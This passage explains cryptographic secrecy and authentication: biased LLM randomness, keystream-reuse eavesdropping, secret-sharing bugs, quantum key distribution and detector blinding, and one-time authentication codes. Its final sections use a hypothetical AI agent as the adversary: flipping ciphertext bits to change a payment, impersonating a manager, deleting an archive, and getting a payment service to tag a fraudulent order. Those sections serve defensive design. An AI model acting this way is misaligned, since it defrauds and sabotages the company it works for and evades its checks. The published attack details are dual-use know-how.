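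The bias also appears when a model is asked for a plain random number. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random integer from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. Told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. It chose heads in 85% of coin flips. Models from five other families also each favoured one number.

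*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 samples for each. When each sample came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. When a model wrote all 1,000 samples in one reply, the median pass rate was 7%, perhaps because it could see its earlier answers and balance them. Such balancing would be a flaw in generating a secret, because it makes later choices depend on earlier ones.

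Longer outputs are not reliably more random. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), several models were asked for random 16-character strings, and every model favoured some characters over others across the 16,000 characters collected from it. However, *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the tested models chose four-digit PINs almost evenly, although they were biased on smaller choices. One model, Kimi-k2.5, chose integers from −10 to 10 nearly evenly in English but always gave the same one in Chinese. Good results in one setting therefore don't guarantee that a model will be unpredictable in another.

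Tools largely solve the problem for passwords. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) notes that strong models can produce good random numbers by running a program or by working through a generator's steps in their reasoning. Such a generator needs an unpredictable starting value, but programmers often write a fixed one into their code, and if the model picks the value itself, its bias returns.

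### Key reuse in mobile calls

A 4G network encrypts a voice call by XORing it with a key stream. A cipher computes the stream from the connection's key, a packet counter, a channel number and the direction of travel, and changing any of these inputs changes the stream. Two calls made in quick succession can share a radio connection and its key. Some base stations reset the counter for the second call and kept the channel number, so both calls got the same stream.

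In 2020 researchers turned this into ReVoLTE, a way to listen to calls. The eavesdropper records the encrypted radio signal of a call, then quickly phones one of the two people and records the signal of that call too. The eavesdropper knows what both parties said in the second call, so XORing its sound data with the encrypted version gives the key stream, which also decrypts the first call. CASA, a security research centre at Ruhr University Bochum, explains that five minutes of conversation with the victim decrypts five minutes of the earlier call.

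The method did not depend on any weakness in the cipher and would have worked just as well with a truly random key stream, for the same reason that Gardner's team could read messages from duplicated Soviet pages. The 4G standards tell manufacturers not to reuse the counters, but Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2020) points out that the standards run to about 7,000 pages.

The researchers found that 12 of the 15 base stations they tested, mainly in Germany, reused the keystream, according to Montsecure's *ReVoLTE Attack*, their own page about the work. The sample was random but small, so if the stations were typical, the true share at that time was probably between 52% and 96%. They also published an app that finds networks with the fault, so that operators could correct it.

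The same mistake has since appeared in software that splits keys. Silence Laboratories makes a product that lets several devices sign together without any of them holding the whole key. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed it for five weeks and listed 15 problems in *Silence Laboratories Silent Shard* (2024). It rated two of them as high severity. One of those was that the channels between the devices could reuse nonces, numbers that should change with every message so that each message has a different key stream.

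### Faults in software that splits secrets

Shamir's scheme takes few lines of code, but programmers have still made mistakes implementing it. Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) reported a fault in six libraries for threshold signatures, including one from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The share at x = 0 is the secret itself, so no participant may hold it. The libraries used each participant's ID number as x and checked that it wasn't zero. But the scheme's arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed modulus, so a nonzero ID that was a multiple of the modulus passed the check and still gave its holder the secret.

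In the earlier example with the line 11 + 5x modulo 17, a dishonest participant can choose the ID 17, which passes the check because it isn't zero. Their share is 11 + 85 = 96, which leaves a remainder of 11, the secret. One participant can therefore get the whole secret, whatever the threshold. A related fault let a participant crash the others' devices. An ID of 18 acts like an ID of 1, so using both in the calculation requires division by zero. Five of the six projects had fixed the faults within two weeks of the last warnings.

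The opposite kind of attack raises the threshold. When no single dealer can be trusted, each holder chooses a random polynomial, and the sum of these polynomials determines the shares. If the software doesn't check the length of each polynomial, a dishonest holder can send one with an extra term. With a threshold of two, the honest holders contribute lines, but the extra term makes the sum a quadratic, which takes three shares to determine. The secret stays hidden, but two honest holders can't recover it. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes an investigation of faulty key generation that led to ten disclosures.

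Audits can also recommend changes that weaken a system. Heiderich and Conde found that Privy's library sometimes drew a zero for the highest coefficient, rated this a high-severity fault, and recommended a check to prevent it. They reasoned correctly that a zero there lets one fewer holder than the threshold recover a byte of the secret. This happens to at least one byte in about 12% of splits of a 32-byte key. But the holders can't tell which byte it is, and if they assume a zero coefficient, they are right once in 256 times, exactly as often as by guessing the byte.

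The check broke perfect secrecy, just as banning zero slopes does in the example modulo 17. With a threshold of two, each holder can rule out one of the 256 possible values of each secret byte. The loss is trivial for one split, but if the owner splits the same secret again, the holder gets a new share and can usually rule out another value. By this reasoning, about 36 wrong values per byte remain after 500 splits and fewer than one after 1,500.

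MacPherson (2025) reports in *Allowing zero leading coefficients in our open-source SSS library* that another firm, Cypher Stack, warned Privy about the problem in July 2023. Privy kept the check after a further analysis with Cure53. Cure53 reversed its advice in April 2024, and Privy removed the check in January 2025 after a fourth firm raised the same point. MacPherson says that Privy's own users were never at risk, because an attacker would have had to make the system split one key thousands of times.

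Several other products needed fewer shares to recover a secret than their users believed. Bitcoin Wiki's *Shamir Secret Snakeoil* criticises two wallets, and RustSec, the Rust programming community's list of faulty packages, covers two libraries in *Threshold value is ignored (all shares are n=3)* and *Bias of Polynomial Coefficients in Secret Sharing*.

| Software | Coding mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
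| Armory, a Bitcoin wallet | Repeated hashing instead of random coefficients, with other errors | The first share and any other reveal the secret, whatever the threshold |
| HTC Exodus phone | Coefficients that depended on each other | Two of five contacts could recover the key, instead of three |
| HTC Exodus, one firmware version | Generator always started from the same value | One contact could recover the key |
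| "shamir" library for Rust | Ignored the user's chosen threshold | Three shares were always enough |
| "sharks" library for Rust | Never drew a zero coefficient | One share short of the threshold is enough after about 500 to 1,500 splits of the same secret |

The small example shows the Exodus fault. If holder 1 knows that the slope is always 5, they can compute the secret from the share 16 alone, as 16 − 5 = 11. The wallet maker Ledger, whose researchers found the fault, says that HTC has fixed it. The "sharks" library had no fix when RustSec published its warning, because nobody could reach its maintainer. Another programmer released a corrected copy under a new name.

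Bitcoin Wiki argues that most owners shouldn't split their keys, because spending the money means rebuilding the key on one device, as Shamir's cheque-signing device did. It recommends requiring signatures from several independent keys instead. It also claims that perhaps the vast majority of secret-sharing programs have faults, but it gives no count, and the page is a case against such products, not a survey of them.

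### What audits miss

Internet scans cover only machines that respond to public connections, not disks, internal company networks or wallets, and they recognise only certain faults. The shared-prime test finds a weak key only if another key in the collection shares one of its primes. Suppose a million devices each make an RSA key from a generator with 2<sup>47</sup> possible starting values. The chance that any two of them start from the same value is about 1 in 280, so the test would almost certainly find no weak keys, although an attacker who knew the generator could find every key.

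Researchers add tests for particular faults as they learn of them. *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (2025) describes checks on the keys people use to log in to remote computers. The checks look for shared primes, for any of the first million primes as a factor, and for matches with keys that known faulty software produces, such as a version of the Debian operating system from the 2000s whose generator had only 32,768 starting values for each type of key. A generator with an undiscovered fault would pass all these checks, as Wolff's key sheets passed the American count in 1940.

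Weak passwords written by language models get past automatic checks for a similar reason. Companies use secret scanners to find passwords that developers have left in their code, but these programs can't detect that a model made up a password, according to CSO Online's *LLM-generated passwords are indefensible. Your codebase may already prove it* (2026). Strength meters also overrate such passwords.

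Human reviews mostly cover open-source code and companies that pay for them. Coinspect had to take apart closed Android apps and browser extensions to see how they made recovery phrases, and expects there are more faulty wallets it hasn't found. Reviews are also short. Cure53 had two people spend two days on Privy's library, and two more firms reviewed the same lines before Cure53 changed its mind.

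The published faults therefore show which mistakes happen but not how often. Nobody has counted the programs that split secrets correctly, and a company that finds a fault may fix it without telling anyone. Only the surveys of RSA keys and base stations have a known total against which to count faults, and both concern systems with computational security. Nobody has surveyed one-time pads in current use, since two parties who exchange keys by hand leave nothing on the internet to scan.

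## Quantum key distribution as a supply of one-time keys

Two parties who can't meet to exchange a pad may still be able to make one at a distance. In quantum key distribution (QKD), one party sends the other faint pulses of light, and an eavesdropper who measures them causes errors that the two parties can detect. The security proofs hold however much computing power the eavesdropper has. *Quantum Key Distribution* (2011), a review of the field, concluded that QKD combined with a one-time pad withstands any advance in technology or algorithms, leaving aside flaws in the equipment.

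### How much key a pad needs

A compressed phone call takes roughly 24,000 bits a second in each direction, so an hour of conversation needs about 173 million bits of key. The table compares this with the key needed for a day's traffic in an office of 100 people who each use 2 gigabytes, and for an AI model with a trillion one-byte weights.

| To encrypt | Key needed | By satellite | By 10 km of fibre |
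|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour phone call | 173 million bits | 161 nights | 1.5 seconds |
| Office traffic for a day | 1.6 trillion bits | 4,100 years | 3.8 hours |
| Weights of a large model | 8 trillion bits | 20,500 years | 19 hours |

The satellite column assumes one pass a night yielding 1.07 million bits, the best yield of the Chinese microsatellite Jinan-1 according to Stellenbosch University's *South Africa and China establish record-breaking 12,900 km ultra-secure quantum satellite link* (2025). The fibre column uses 115.8 million bits a second, the rate a Chinese laboratory reached in 2023. Ordinary fibre loses half its light every 15 kilometres, so a 100-kilometre link would deliver roughly a sixtieth of that rate and take about ten days to supply the key for one day at the office.

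A courier with a 20-terabyte hard drive can carry enough key for 20 copies of the model's weights. Jinan-1 would need about 410,000 years to deliver as much. The main argument for QKD over couriers, given in the 2011 review, is that the recipient can't tell from a key whether an untrustworthy courier has copied it. QKD by satellite therefore makes most sense for short messages. Jinan-1's best pass would deliver enough key to encrypt about 22,000 words of plain text.

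### The BB84 protocol

Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the first QKD protocol, now called BB84, in 1984. For each photon, the sender picks a random bit and a random basis, meaning the pair of polarization directions that stand for 0 and 1. One basis (+) uses horizontal and vertical, and the other (×) uses the two diagonals. The receiver measures each photon in a basis they also choose at random. If the bases match, the receiver gets the sender's bit, and if they differ, the result is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

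| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sender's basis | + | × | + | × | + | + | × | × |
| Receiver's basis | + | + | + | × | × | + | × | + |
| Receiver's result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kept | 1 | | 1 | 1 | | 0 | 1 | |

After the photons arrive, the two parties announce their bases, but not their bits, and discard the bits for which the bases differed. They then openly compare some of the remaining bits to check for errors and discard the bits they compared, as *A Survey on Satellite Communication System Security* describes.

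An eavesdropper can't copy a photon and pass on the original, because quantum physics rules out copying an unknown state. They can measure the photon and send a replacement, but they have to guess which basis to measure it in. A wrong guess, which happens half the time, gives the receiver the wrong bit half the time, so this attack puts errors in a quarter of the bits the two parties keep. If the two parties compare 100 of those bits, the chance of seeing no errors is 0.75<sup>100</sup>, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

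Real equipment also makes errors, and the parties can't tell those from an eavesdropper's, so they assume that an eavesdropper caused them all. They correct the errors by exchanging extra information openly. Then they put the key through a publicly chosen function that mixes its bits and gives a shorter output, about which the eavesdropper knows almost nothing. If the photons are perfect, the key is long and the error rate is e, the fraction that remains is

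1 − 2h(e)

where h(e) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability e. One h(e) pays for correcting the errors and the other for what the eavesdropper may have learned. At an error rate of 1%, 84% of the key remains. At 5% it is 43%, and at 11% nothing is left and the parties have to give up the attempt.

Shannon's bound on key length doesn't apply to quantum key distribution, because it assumes that the eavesdropper sees the same signal as the receiver. But quantum key distribution has a small chance of failure, since an eavesdropper might by luck cause too few errors to be detected. *Microsatellite-based real-time quantum key distribution* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) sets this chance at one in ten billion for Jinan-1. A one-time pad made from such a key falls short of perfect secrecy by about that much, and more computing power doesn't widen the gap.

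### What the proof assumes

The proof requires quantum physics to be correct, the parties' random choices to be unpredictable, and their open discussion to be authentic. Without authentication, an adversary could pose as each party to the other, run BB84 with both, and end up with both keys. The parties can prevent this with authentication codes, which need a short shared key to start with. Each session uses a little of that key and makes more, so the 2011 review calls "quantum key growing" a more appropriate name.

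Post-quantum signatures can replace the shared key. This introduces a hardness assumption, but the assumption has to hold only during the exchange, because forging a signature later does not help an attacker read recorded traffic.

The devices must also behave as the proof describes, and ordinary lasers don't. BB84 calls for single photons, but a weak laser pulse sometimes contains two or more. An eavesdropper can keep one, wait for the parties to announce their bases, and then measure it without causing an error. Jinan-1's main pulses contained about 0.8 photons on average. On a link that loses nearly all the light, more than half the pulses the receiver detects would have started with at least two photons.

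To protect against attacks on pulses with several photons, the sender randomly mixes in decoy pulses of other brightnesses. An eavesdropper who treats multi-photon pulses differently changes the arrival rates of bright and dim pulses by different amounts. The parties can use those rates to work out how many of their bits came from single photons. This process removes much of the key. In a 300-second pass over the city of Jinan in September 2022, Li and colleagues collected 2 million bits with matching bases. The error rate never rose above 1.8%, but only 406,784 secure bits remained.

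### Satellites, relays and what the keys encrypt

In 2017, China's first quantum satellite, Micius, gave stations in China and Austria, 7,600 kilometres apart, a shared secret key. It made a separate key with each station, XORed the two keys and announced the result. The Chinese station XORed that result with its own key to get the Austrian one, as *Satellite-relayed intercontinental quantum network* (2018) explains. Anyone who overheard the announcement learned nothing about either key on its own, because it was one key encrypted with the other as a one-time pad. But the satellite held both keys, so the users had to trust whoever built and controlled it.

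Jinan-1 works the same way with a payload about a tenth of the weight, and it can deliver finished keys while it is still overhead. It linked Beijing and Stellenbosch in South Africa, 12,900 kilometres apart, as reported in *Nature* in March 2025. The satellite acted as a trusted relay (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025).

Land networks need relays too. *1002 km Twin-Field Quantum Key Distribution with Finite-Key Analysis* (2024) reports an experiment over 1,002 kilometres of fibre using twin-field QKD, in which both parties send light to a station between them, but at such distances the method yields far less than one bit of key a second. China's 2,000-kilometre line from Beijing to Shanghai instead passes through 32 trusted nodes. An intruder who controlled one of these nodes could read any key it relayed without causing errors. Users could limit this risk by XORing keys that came through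 different relays, so that an adversary would need every key.

Few of these links have fed a one-time pad:

| Link | Key yield | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Micius, China–Austria, images | 61,000 to 398,000 bits a pass at the Chinese stations | One-time pad, for two images of about 5 kilobytes |
| Micius, China–Austria, video call | Same | AES-128, with a new key every second |
| Jinan-1, China–South Africa | Up to 1.07 million bits a pass | One-time pad, for images |
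| Proposed satellite service for hospitals in Spain and Portugal | Sufficient with a hybrid method | Quantum keys combined with conventional cryptography |
| United States–Spain video call, November 2026 | Quantum keys on short local links only | Post-quantum cryptography on the long links |

The 2017 video call lasted 75 minutes and moved about 2 gigabytes of data. It used a new 128-bit AES key every second, or 576,000 bits of quantum key in total, whereas a one-time pad would have needed about 16 billion. The call was therefore only as secure as AES. *Quantum Key Distribution in the Iberian Peninsula* (Domínguez Tubío, Badás Aldecocea and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same compromise for hospitals.

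One-time pads are practical when messages are very short. *Experimental Quantum-enhanced Cryptographic Remote Control* describes a system that encrypts short commands to a device with quantum keys. If a command went missing, the two ends could lose their place in the pad, so each command includes an unencrypted number identifying the stretch of key it used. After an error, both ends discard that stretch and continue.

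Better equipment should raise the yields. In *Real-time gigahertz free-space quantum key distribution within an emulated satellite overpass*, Roger, Singh and colleagues (2023) produced 4.58 million bits of key in a laboratory imitation of one satellite pass, enough to encrypt about a minute and a half of phone conversation.

### Blinded detectors

A real quantum key distribution device can depart badly from the model. In *Hacking Commercial Quantum Cryptography Systems by Tailored Bright Illumination*, Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010) found that they could use a laser to control the detectors in two commercial systems from outside.

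The detectors normally respond to a single photon, but under steady bright light they click only when the power passes a threshold. The eavesdropper measures each of the sender's photons in a random basis, then sends the receiver a bright pulse with the measured polarization and a power just above that threshold. If the receiver has chosen the same basis, all the light reaches one detector and it clicks. Otherwise, the light splits between two detectors and neither clicks.

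The receiver therefore records only the bits for which the eavesdropper correctly guessed the receiver's basis. After the sender and receiver discard the photons for which their bases differed, the eavesdropper has a complete copy of the key and has caused no extra errors. The missing detections look like ordinary losses on the line. Another team carried out the whole attack on an experimental link in 2011.

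Manufacturers can add a monitor for bright light or vary the detectors' sensitivity at random, but these patches address only known attacks. Makarov's group later defeated a random-sensitivity patch in a commercial system. In 2012, Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed a more thorough solution that doesn't require trusted detectors. Both parties send photons to a station between them, which announces only whether each pair matched in a certain way. The announcement doesn't reveal the bits, so the key stays secret even if the adversary runs the station. Twin-field QKD offers the same protection, but both methods still require trusted lasers.

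Theorists have also been extending the proofs to cover known flaws. Some older attacks shift a photon's arrival time so that one detector is more likely to register it than the other. *Security of quantum key distribution with passive basis choice and detection-efficiency mismatch* (2026) addresses unequal detectors in a realistic satellite system, and *Finite-key security analysis of decoy-state QKD with source and detector imperfections* (2026) covers flaws in both the source and the detectors. These proofs still cover only the flaws that researchers have thought to include.

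### Device-independent QKD

Device-independent QKD drops the assumptions about how the equipment works inside. Ishihara, Brendan and colleagues propose a version built from common optical parts in *Long-distance device-independent quantum key distribution with standard optics tools* (2025), and their calculations suggest that it would work over longer distances than existing designs. The parties test their devices with a game. In each round, both devices receive a random bit and return a bit. If both inputs are 1, the devices win by giving different answers. Otherwise, they win by giving the same answer. Devices that follow a plan fixed in advance can win at most 75% of rounds, while devices that share entangled particles can win about 85%. A score well above 75% therefore shows that the answers didn't exist beforehand for an eavesdropper to copy, even if the eavesdropper built the devices.

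The devices must still be unable to send their answers out of the room, and the parties still need random inputs and an authentic channel. The method is also extremely slow. *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (2026) reports an experiment that entangled pairs of atoms at the ends of an 11-kilometre fibre. It made 1.2 million pairs in 624 hours, each yielding an estimated 0.112 bits of key. That is about 134,000 bits in 26 days, or one bit every 17 seconds. At that rate, producing the key for an hour's phone call would take about 90 years. The researchers also found positive key rates at up to 100 kilometres, but only in the idealised case of unlimited rounds.

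### The official objections and the replies

Security agencies accept the theory behind QKD but mostly advise against using it. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* lists five objections. QKD doesn't authenticate the sender, it needs special equipment, its relays add cost and insider risk, its hardware is hard to validate, and anyone who disturbs the line can stop the supply of keys. The agency revised its statement in October 2026 but did not change its position. According to Ivezic's *NSA Still Says No to QKD, With a New Certification Case* (2026), the agency added that a certified device can become less secure in use.

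The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took the same position in August 2025. Its *Quantum networking technologies* rules out support for government or military use of QKD and advises other sectors not to rely on it alone. The US Department of War went further in a 2026 strategy, refusing to accept QKD as a security solution, according to Quantum Computing Report's *Department of War Unveils Enterprise Post-Quantum Cryptography Strategy to Insulate Defense Networks*.

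The most important objection to using QKD for one-time pads is its speed. In their *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, the French, German and Dutch agencies ANSSI, BSI and NLNCSA and the Swedish Armed Forces point out that security against an unbounded adversary needs a quantum channel as fast as the data channel, which is far beyond QKD for most uses. Using the keys with AES instead gives up that security. The agencies also found no complete written security proof for any practical protocol, and noted that one protocol in commercial use had turned out to be insecure. Where the parties can deliver keys safely beforehand, the agencies suggest using those keys directly. ANSSI's *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?* accepts limited use of QKD as an extra layer on point-to-point links, but warns against letting its cost draw money from defences against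 current attacks, which overwhelmingly don't exploit weak cryptography.

Supporters of QKD reply that a system can draw keys from both QKD and post-quantum algorithms. A group including BT, Toshiba and the Swiss manufacturer ID Quantique therefore called the choice between them a "false dichotomy" in Quantum Communications Hub's *Community Response to the NCSC 2020 Quantum Security Technologies White Paper* (2020). Most members of the group sell QKD equipment or have invested in it. Sych, Kodukhov and colleagues, who work for the QKD company Terra Quantum, also rejected the NSA's view in *Applicability of QKD* (2023). *Quantum Cryptography*, a policy report from the Center for the Study of the Presidency and Congress, describes signs of some progress on each of the NSA's five objections.

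There is evidence of that progress on interruptions. Eurasia Review's *Can Quantum Technology Save The Internet?* cites a 2025 study of China's national network, in which the key service between Harbin and Beijing was down for 5.13 hours in ten weeks, or 0.3% of the time. Between Beijing and Wuhan it was never down, because the network had alternative routes. But those routes run through more trusted nodes, so reducing interruptions this way makes the trusted-node problem worse. The point about combining keys is sound and answers the charge that QKD is useless, but it doesn't answer the four European agencies, because a hybrid system that supplies keys to AES is still only computationally secure.

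### After the AI attacks of late 2026

The NSA's case against QKD rested partly on the argument that post-quantum cryptography offers the same confidentiality with a better understood risk. Anthropic's lattice papers have made that argument harder to maintain, because Anthropic has lowered its confidence in structured lattices. QKD doesn't depend on lattices to hide the key.

The official advice did not change. The list of actions the NSA issued on 2 December, which MeriTalk reproduces, doesn't include QKD. Eurasia Review's analysis, written two days later, concluded that quantum experiments should not delay post-quantum migration, though it was sympathetic to QKD. This is reasonable, since the new attack is impractical at the sizes in use and QKD can't reach a phone or an ordinary website.

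The AI results favour only some kinds of QKD. A link that feeds AES would fail if a model found a practical attack on AES, and one that relies on lattice signatures could fail if a model learned to forge them during an exchange. Only a link that uses pre-shared authentication keys and a one-time pad is safe from new mathematics. Its lasers, detectors and relays could still be attacked, and a more capable model could be better at finding flaws like the one that allowed attackers to blind detectors.

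### Limiting what the adversary receives or stores

Information-theoretic secrecy without a long key is also possible if something other than quantum physics keeps part of the signal from the adversary. In 1975 Aaron Wyner analysed one such case, the wiretap channel, in which the eavesdropper's copy of a signal is noisier than the receiver's. Suppose the receiver gets every bit correctly and the eavesdropper gets 11% of them wrong. The sender can hide one bit by sending 20 random bits whose XOR equals it. The receiver XORs them and recovers the bit, but the eavesdropper's answer is right only 50.3% of the time. No amount of intelligence can remove the noise afterwards, but a bigger antenna might have avoided it, and the sender can't check what antenna the eavesdropper has.

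Maurer's 1992 bounded-storage model assumes instead that the adversary's memory is limited. A transmitter broadcasts random bits faster than anyone can store them. Two parties use a short shared key to pick, say, 20 positions, and the XOR of the bits at those positions becomes one bit of a pad. An adversary who kept a random half of the broadcast has all 20 bits about once in a million times and otherwise knows nothing about the pad bit. Even if the adversary steals the short key later, it can't recover the bits it didn't store. Cheap storage has made the condition hard to meet. A broadcast of a trillion bits a second would take three months to fill an exabyte, and the largest cloud companies already have many exabytes.

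## What a withheld secret can and cannot stop an AI agent from doing

A one-time pad stops an adversary from reading a message but not from changing it. Suppose a company sends its bank the order PAY 100 under a one-time pad, and an AI agent controls a computer along the route. Computers usually store the character 1 as the bits 00110001 and the character 9 as 00111001, which differ in one bit. If the agent flips that bit of the ciphertext, the bank decrypts the order as PAY 900.

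| Fifth character of the order | Bits |
|---|---|
| Plaintext, the character 1 | 00110001 |
| Key | 10100110 |
| Ciphertext the company sends | 10010111 |
| Ciphertext after the agent's change | 10011111 |
| Result when the bank applies the key, the character 9 | 00111001 |

An agent can change the amount in a payment order encrypted with a one-time pad by altering the ciphertext, even though it doesn't know the key. Perfect secrecy still holds, because the agent learns nothing from the ciphertext. It only has to know or guess the position of the amount and its first digit. A wrong guess can produce an invalid order. For example, a change meant for a different first digit could turn PAY 200 into PAY :00, which the bank would reject. But an agent that wrote the invoice knows the amount. If the altered order is valid, the bank can't detect the change, because under a one-time pad every possible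 ciphertext decrypts to some message. *Perfect Secrecy and Statistical Authentication* (Wichs and Dippel, 2017) concludes that the pad provides no authenticity.

### One-time authentication codes

*Codes Which Detect Deception* (1974), by Edgar Gilbert, Jessie MacWilliams and Neil Sloane of Bell Laboratories, is about how to detect such changes. Its example is a casino whose manager reports less than the slot machines take in and keeps the difference. The owner fits each machine with a device that encrypts the day's takings under a secret key and punches the result on a paper tape, which the manager mails to the owner. The manager can swap the tape for another, but doesn't know what to punch on it without the key. The encryption doesn't need to hide the takings, which the manager already knows.

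Most systems now send the message together with a tag, which the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two differ. In the simplest code the key is a pair of random numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. The tag for a message m is

a × m + b, modulo p

Take p = 17, a = 5 and b = 11. The tag for message 3 is 26, which leaves 9. This is the line from the secret-sharing example, and the tag is the share that holder 3 received. A forger who sees message 3 with tag 9 knows one point on the line and wants the value at another, say message 4. For every possible a, exactly one b fits the tag it has seen:

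| a | b that fits | Tag for message 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 |

The other thirteen values of a give the other thirteen tags. All 17 tags are equally likely, so any tag the forger attaches to message 4 is right with probability 1/17.

In general, each of the p possible tags on a message m has probability 1/p, because for every a exactly one b produces it. For two different messages, m and m′, a given pair of tags fixes both a and b, so the pair has probability 1/p<sup>2</sup>. Dividing 1/p<sup>2</sup> by 1/p gives 1/p, the chance that a particular tag on m′ is correct for a forger who has seen the tag on m. This holds even if the forger chose m. Unlimited computing power lets it list the p keys that fit what it has seen, but it has no reason to prefer any of them.

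The chance of forging a tag can't be zero, because the forger can always guess. *Perfect Integrity?* (Gjøsteen, 2018) quotes a message to a cryptographers' mailing list in which Peter Fairbrother gives the extreme case of a one-bit tag. The attacker has no advantage in guessing the bit but is still right half the time. So although secrecy can be perfect, authentication can only make forgery as unlikely as the tag's length allows.

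The simple code is not secure if the sender uses the same key for a second tag. Someone who has seen that message 3 gets tag 9 and message 4 gets tag 14 can subtract to find that a is 5, and then that b is 11. The sender can prevent this by keeping a and using a new b for each message, which acts as a one-time pad for the tag. According to Pintore's *Information Theoretic MACs* (2020), the key needs at least (ℓ + 1)n bits to hold the chance of forgery to 2<sup>−n</sup> for each of ℓ messages. One a and ℓ values of b, each n bits long, meet that bound exactly. For 1,000 payment orders with 128-bit tags, the key is about 16 kilobytes.

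The simple code also needs a key twice as long as the message. Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter removed this cost in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981), with a key that grows roughly with the logarithm of the message's length. Alomair and Poovendran (2009), in *Information Theoratically Secure Encryption*, credit them with the first use of such functions for authentication. A later design cuts the message into blocks m<sub>1</sub> to m<sub>L</sub>, uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and computes

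m<sub>1</sub>r + m<sub>2</sub>r<sup>2</sup> + … + m<sub>L</sub>r<sup>L</sup> + b, modulo p

where r and b are the key. If two messages of the same length differ, the difference between their polynomials takes any given value for at most L choices of r, so a forgery succeeds with probability at most L/p. For a one-gigabyte file in 128-bit blocks, L is about 62 million and the chance is about 2 in 10<sup>31</sup>, with a key of some 256 bits. Shannon's bound has no counterpart here. Hiding a gigabyte takes a gigabyte of key, but protecting it from undetected changes takes a key shorter than this sentence.

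### The checker

With such a code, a secret can control whether an action happens. If the bank pays only when the tag is valid, an agent without the key can't make it pay except by a lucky guess, however intelligent the agent is. The guarantee applies only at the bank's check, and only if the check works in a certain way.

The checker has to limit the number of guesses. Each wrong guess eliminates at most one of the p possible keys, so q guesses succeed with probability at most q/p. The limit hardly matters with 128-bit tags, since an agent making a billion attempts a second for a century would have about one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of succeeding. But an agent can find a six-digit code in at most a million tries, so the code is secure only because the account locks after a few failures.

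The checker also has to hold the secret, which makes it a target. To avoid this, designers often store only a hash of a password. An agent that reads the hash can still test guesses on its own machines, where no rule limits the number of attempts. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's unreleased lattice paper. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, somebody had recovered the title by the next morning. A long random password would withstand such guessing by today's computers, but an unbounded adversary could find it by trying every value.

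The theorem covers only messages that differ from the one the sender tagged, so an agent can still record PAY 100 with its valid tag and send both again. To prevent this, the sender can number the orders and the receiver can refuse any repeated number. The agent can also block the order, which no code can prevent.

Most importantly, every path to the action has to go through the checker. If a clerk at the same bank can make payments requested by telephone, an agent with a convincing voice doesn't need the tag.

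### An archive that the agent never needs

Suppose a company encrypts a one-gigabyte archive with a one-time pad and keeps the key on a memory card in a safe. Its AI agent has no work to do with the archive but manages to copy the ciphertext. Neither this agent nor any later model can learn anything from the copy except the archive's length, and the company doesn't have to keep improving its defences for that to stay true.

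*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the think tank RAND, describes a contest in which an AI called AIvan tries to intercept a message from Alice to Bob. AIvan grows steadily more capable, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. The defenders respond by moving keys offline, blocking radio signals with shielding, adopting post-quantum algorithms and finally using a one-time pad with a truly random key. Of these ciphers, only the one-time pad stays secure whatever mathematics AIvan discovers. The shielding and offline storage that protect the key are physical measures and can fail.

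The company's agent can still learn the contents in several ways. It can pose as a manager and ask whoever has the combination to fetch a document. It can wait until somebody decrypts a file on a computer it can read. It may have helped write the documents before anyone encrypted them. And if the archive describes an industrial process, a capable model may work out much the same process from published research, because the pad doesn't hide the facts behind the documents.

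The agent can also do damage without learning anything. An agent that can reach the only copy of the ciphertext can delete it, and then the key in the safe can no longer recover the file. A tag would reveal any alteration but would not restore the file. A company worried about sabotage needs backups the agent cannot access, because secrecy does not prevent deletion.

### A service that holds the credential

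Most agents are useful only because they can act on accounts, so their owners have to give them some access. A purchasing agent might send its orders to a payment service that holds the key, tags each order and forwards it to the bank. The agent never sees the key, and the theorem guarantees that it can't tag an order itself, so disconnecting it from the service ends its ability to pay.

While connected to the service, an agent can ask it to tag any message. Wichs and Dippel define forgery as choosing one message, receiving its tag, and then producing a valid tag for a different message. An agent that gets the service to tag PAY 900 has therefore not committed forgery, and the payment counts as genuine under their definition. The casino had the same weakness, because Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane assumed that the manager could not change the takings that went into the encrypting device.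 A manager who empties the coin box before the machine counts it can still send the owner a tape that passes every check.

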